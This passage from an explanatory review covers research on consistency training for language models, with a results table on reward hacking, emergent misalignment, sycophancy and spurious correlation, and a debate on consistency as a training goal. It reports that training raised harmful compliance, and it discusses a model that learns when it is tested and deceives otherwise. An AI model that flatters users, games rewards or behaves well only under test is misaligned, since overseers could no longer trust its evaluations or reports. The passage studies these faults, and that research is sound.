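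- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful behaviour in general. Here, the researchers trained models on risky financial advice and then asked them unrelated questions.
- **Sycophancy:** the model agrees with users who are wrong. These models learned from about 20 examples in which they confirmed a user's correct answer to a sum, and the test was whether they would also confirm incorrect ones.
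- **Spurious correlation:** the model relies on a misleading clue. In this case, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were positive in training but negative in the test.

The researchers started from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a fault, applied a consistency training method and compared how often the fault appeared before and after. Five of the methods create new training examples from the model's own answers:

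- **Self-confidence** generates three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per word or word fragment.
- **Diverse decoding** generates three answers by different procedures, and a separate ranking model picks the best.
- **Multi-view consistency** asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and an answer in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer if at least one of the others agrees with it.
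- **Self-refinement** has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- **Self-rewarding** has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5, and trains it on the answer together with the score.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one of which contains a cue that encourages the fault, such as a user's incorrect answer. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to respond to the prompt with the cue as it does to the prompt without it. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead makes the model's internal activations similar on the two prompts.

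The table gives the share of runs in which the fault became less frequent, then the average change in percentage points. It covers models with up to 20 billion parameters, with roughly 20 to 25 runs per cell. For the comparison in the last row, the researchers used no consistency method and trained each model on its own single most likely answer to each question.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
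|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view consistency | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |
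| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
| Own answers only | 70% (−7.1) | 80% (−0.8) | 40% (+1.2) | 30% (−0.7) |

Across all consistency methods and model sizes, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy fell in only 25%. With the five methods that create new examples, sycophancy fell in 12% to 42% of runs. The remaining runs include any with no change, so these percentages do not show exactly how often each fault grew, but on average sycophancy increased under six of the seven methods.

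Part of the large fall in reward hacking with BCT and ACT may reflect a loss of general ability. Models trained with these methods averaged only 26% and 28% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam where random guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%.

The training also made models comply more with harmful requests, a behavior outside the four faults. Scores on StrongREJECT, which tests for this compliance, rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

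### Why some faults grew

Several of the methods generate candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove when such selection makes a fault more common:

1. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault.
2. The best of k independent answers tends to have a higher score than a single random answer, and the difference grows with k.
3. If η rises with s, the selected answer is therefore more likely to show the fault. If η falls, it is less likely to. If η is flat, selection makes no difference.

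Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is then sycophantic 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers is a low-scoring one only if all three score low, which has a probability of 1/8. It is therefore sycophantic 7/8 × 60% + 1/8 × 40% = 57.5% of the time.

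In the experiments, though, η usually varied by less than ten percentage points between the lowest and highest scores. Selection also did not behave as it would if this effect were strong. When the researchers varied the number of candidates for reward hacking, self-rewarding worked best with one candidate, where there is nothing to select, and had no effect with eight.

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training data. The examples a method produces differ from the model's usual answers, and training on them changes the model whichever candidate the method selects. The table's last row supports this for two of the faults. Training on a model's own most likely answers, without any scoring or selection, reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs.

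Sycophancy, by contrast, barely changed on average when models trained on their own most likely answers, but rose by 4 to 8 points with four of the five methods that create new examples. The researchers therefore think that selecting or refining answers contributes to the increase. The evidence is limited because only multi-view consistency was clearly worse than the simpler training in direct comparisons of matching runs.

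Consistency training may strengthen faults that are stable and weaken those that are not. In one study, sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When a small and a large model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

Results from the largest models fit this idea in part. In models with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking fell in none of the ten runs and rose by an average of 23 points, perhaps because larger models exploit loopholes more systematically. But emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani did not test deception, which they expect to be a stable fault. If they are right, consistency training might entrench deception, the fault that matters most for trust.

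### When consistency training reduces sycophancy

BCT and ACT come from earlier work that reached the opposite conclusion. *Bias-augmented consistency training reduces biased reasoning in chain-of-thought* (Chua et al., 2024) introduced BCT, and *Consistency training helps stop sycophancy and jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) introduced ACT. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it should refuse.

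Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the model's state before training. Both methods use the model's behaviour on a prompt without a biasing cue as the target. An ordinary model usually behaves well on such prompts, so the training extends good behaviour to prompts with the cue. The models in the 2026 experiments were already sycophantic, so the target itself could contain sycophancy, which the training would then copy.

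This explanation does not fully account for the results. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt without a cue asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and mentions no answer from the user. The model has nothing to agree with, so its response can hardly be sycophantic. The loss of ability described above is another possible cause, because a model that can no longer do the calculation might accept whatever answer the user proposes.

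The five methods that create new examples raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but hardly changed it in the version already trained to follow instructions. So the increase may be much smaller in the kind of model most people use. Africa and Mani recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing models again afterwards.

### Consistency as a general training goal

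Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train language models for consistency in general, instead of fixing one kind of inconsistency at a time. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only across answers. For example, a flattering reply may look reasonable until someone compares it with the opposite reply given to a user with the opposite opinion. Checking whether two answers agree is also often easier than writing a correct one, and it needs no labels. The researchers hope that training on some consistency rules will carry over to others, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones.

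Another goal is for models to describe their own behaviour accurately. One proposal is to ask a model for a prompt that would make it break a certain rule, then run that prompt on the same model. If the model breaks the rule, its prediction was right and developers have found a weakness to fix.

Pres and colleagues consider the objection that consistency training may only move the difficulty elsewhere, because someone still has to decide which answers should agree. They reply that stating these relations is usually easier than specifying every answer, and that language models can help check them. A model might also avoid contradictions by giving vague or overcautious answers, so they suggest also rewarding helpfulness or limiting how far the model may drift from its original behaviour. They leave open how often consistency training would make models too rigid, but think some loss of accuracy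 could be worthwhile if it made a model easier to audit.

Another objection is that in machine learning, large general-purpose models have often overtaken systems with hand-designed structure. Pres and colleagues answer that they would constrain what a model does without changing its architecture.

The objections about safety are harder to answer. If people judge whether a model's explanations match its behaviour, training may reward explanations that merely sound convincing. Pres and colleagues accept this risk and advise using human feedback sparingly. Training a model strongly for consistency might also lead it to form a stable picture of itself, including knowledge of when it is being tested. A model with bad aims could use that knowledge to behave well only during tests.

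Some argue that consistent models should be easier to oversee, because a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report that it intends to deceive. They also argue that deception becomes harder to sustain if the consistency rules cover enough situations. Both arguments depend on the training, which can reward a match between a model's self-description and its behaviour only in situations that someone checks. A model that calls itself honest and is honest whenever anyone checks would satisfy every such rule, even if it deceived people the rest of the time.

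### When the measure becomes a target

Training a model on a consistency measure can make the measure less informative. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to lose its value when it becomes a target. In the earlier example, a pass raised the probability that a model was trustworthy from 80% to 92%, because untrustworthy models usually failed. If consistency training lets 95% of both trustworthy and untrustworthy models pass, a pass leaves the probability at 80%, even though consistency scores have improved.

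Testing a model on rules that its developers did not use in training preserves some of that information. For instance, the LLaMA-2 model trained only on implications would have failed a test on negation. However, these tests are less informative if training on some rules carries over to the rest, as Pres and colleagues hope it will. A model could then pass the tests while still being wrong about the world, so testers would also need questions with known answers.

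Failures remain informative even after such training, because breaking a valid rule still proves an error.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants accepted wrong answers more often when the explanation did not contradict itself. Consistency training that removed the contradictions but left the answers wrong could therefore lead people to accept more wrong answers.
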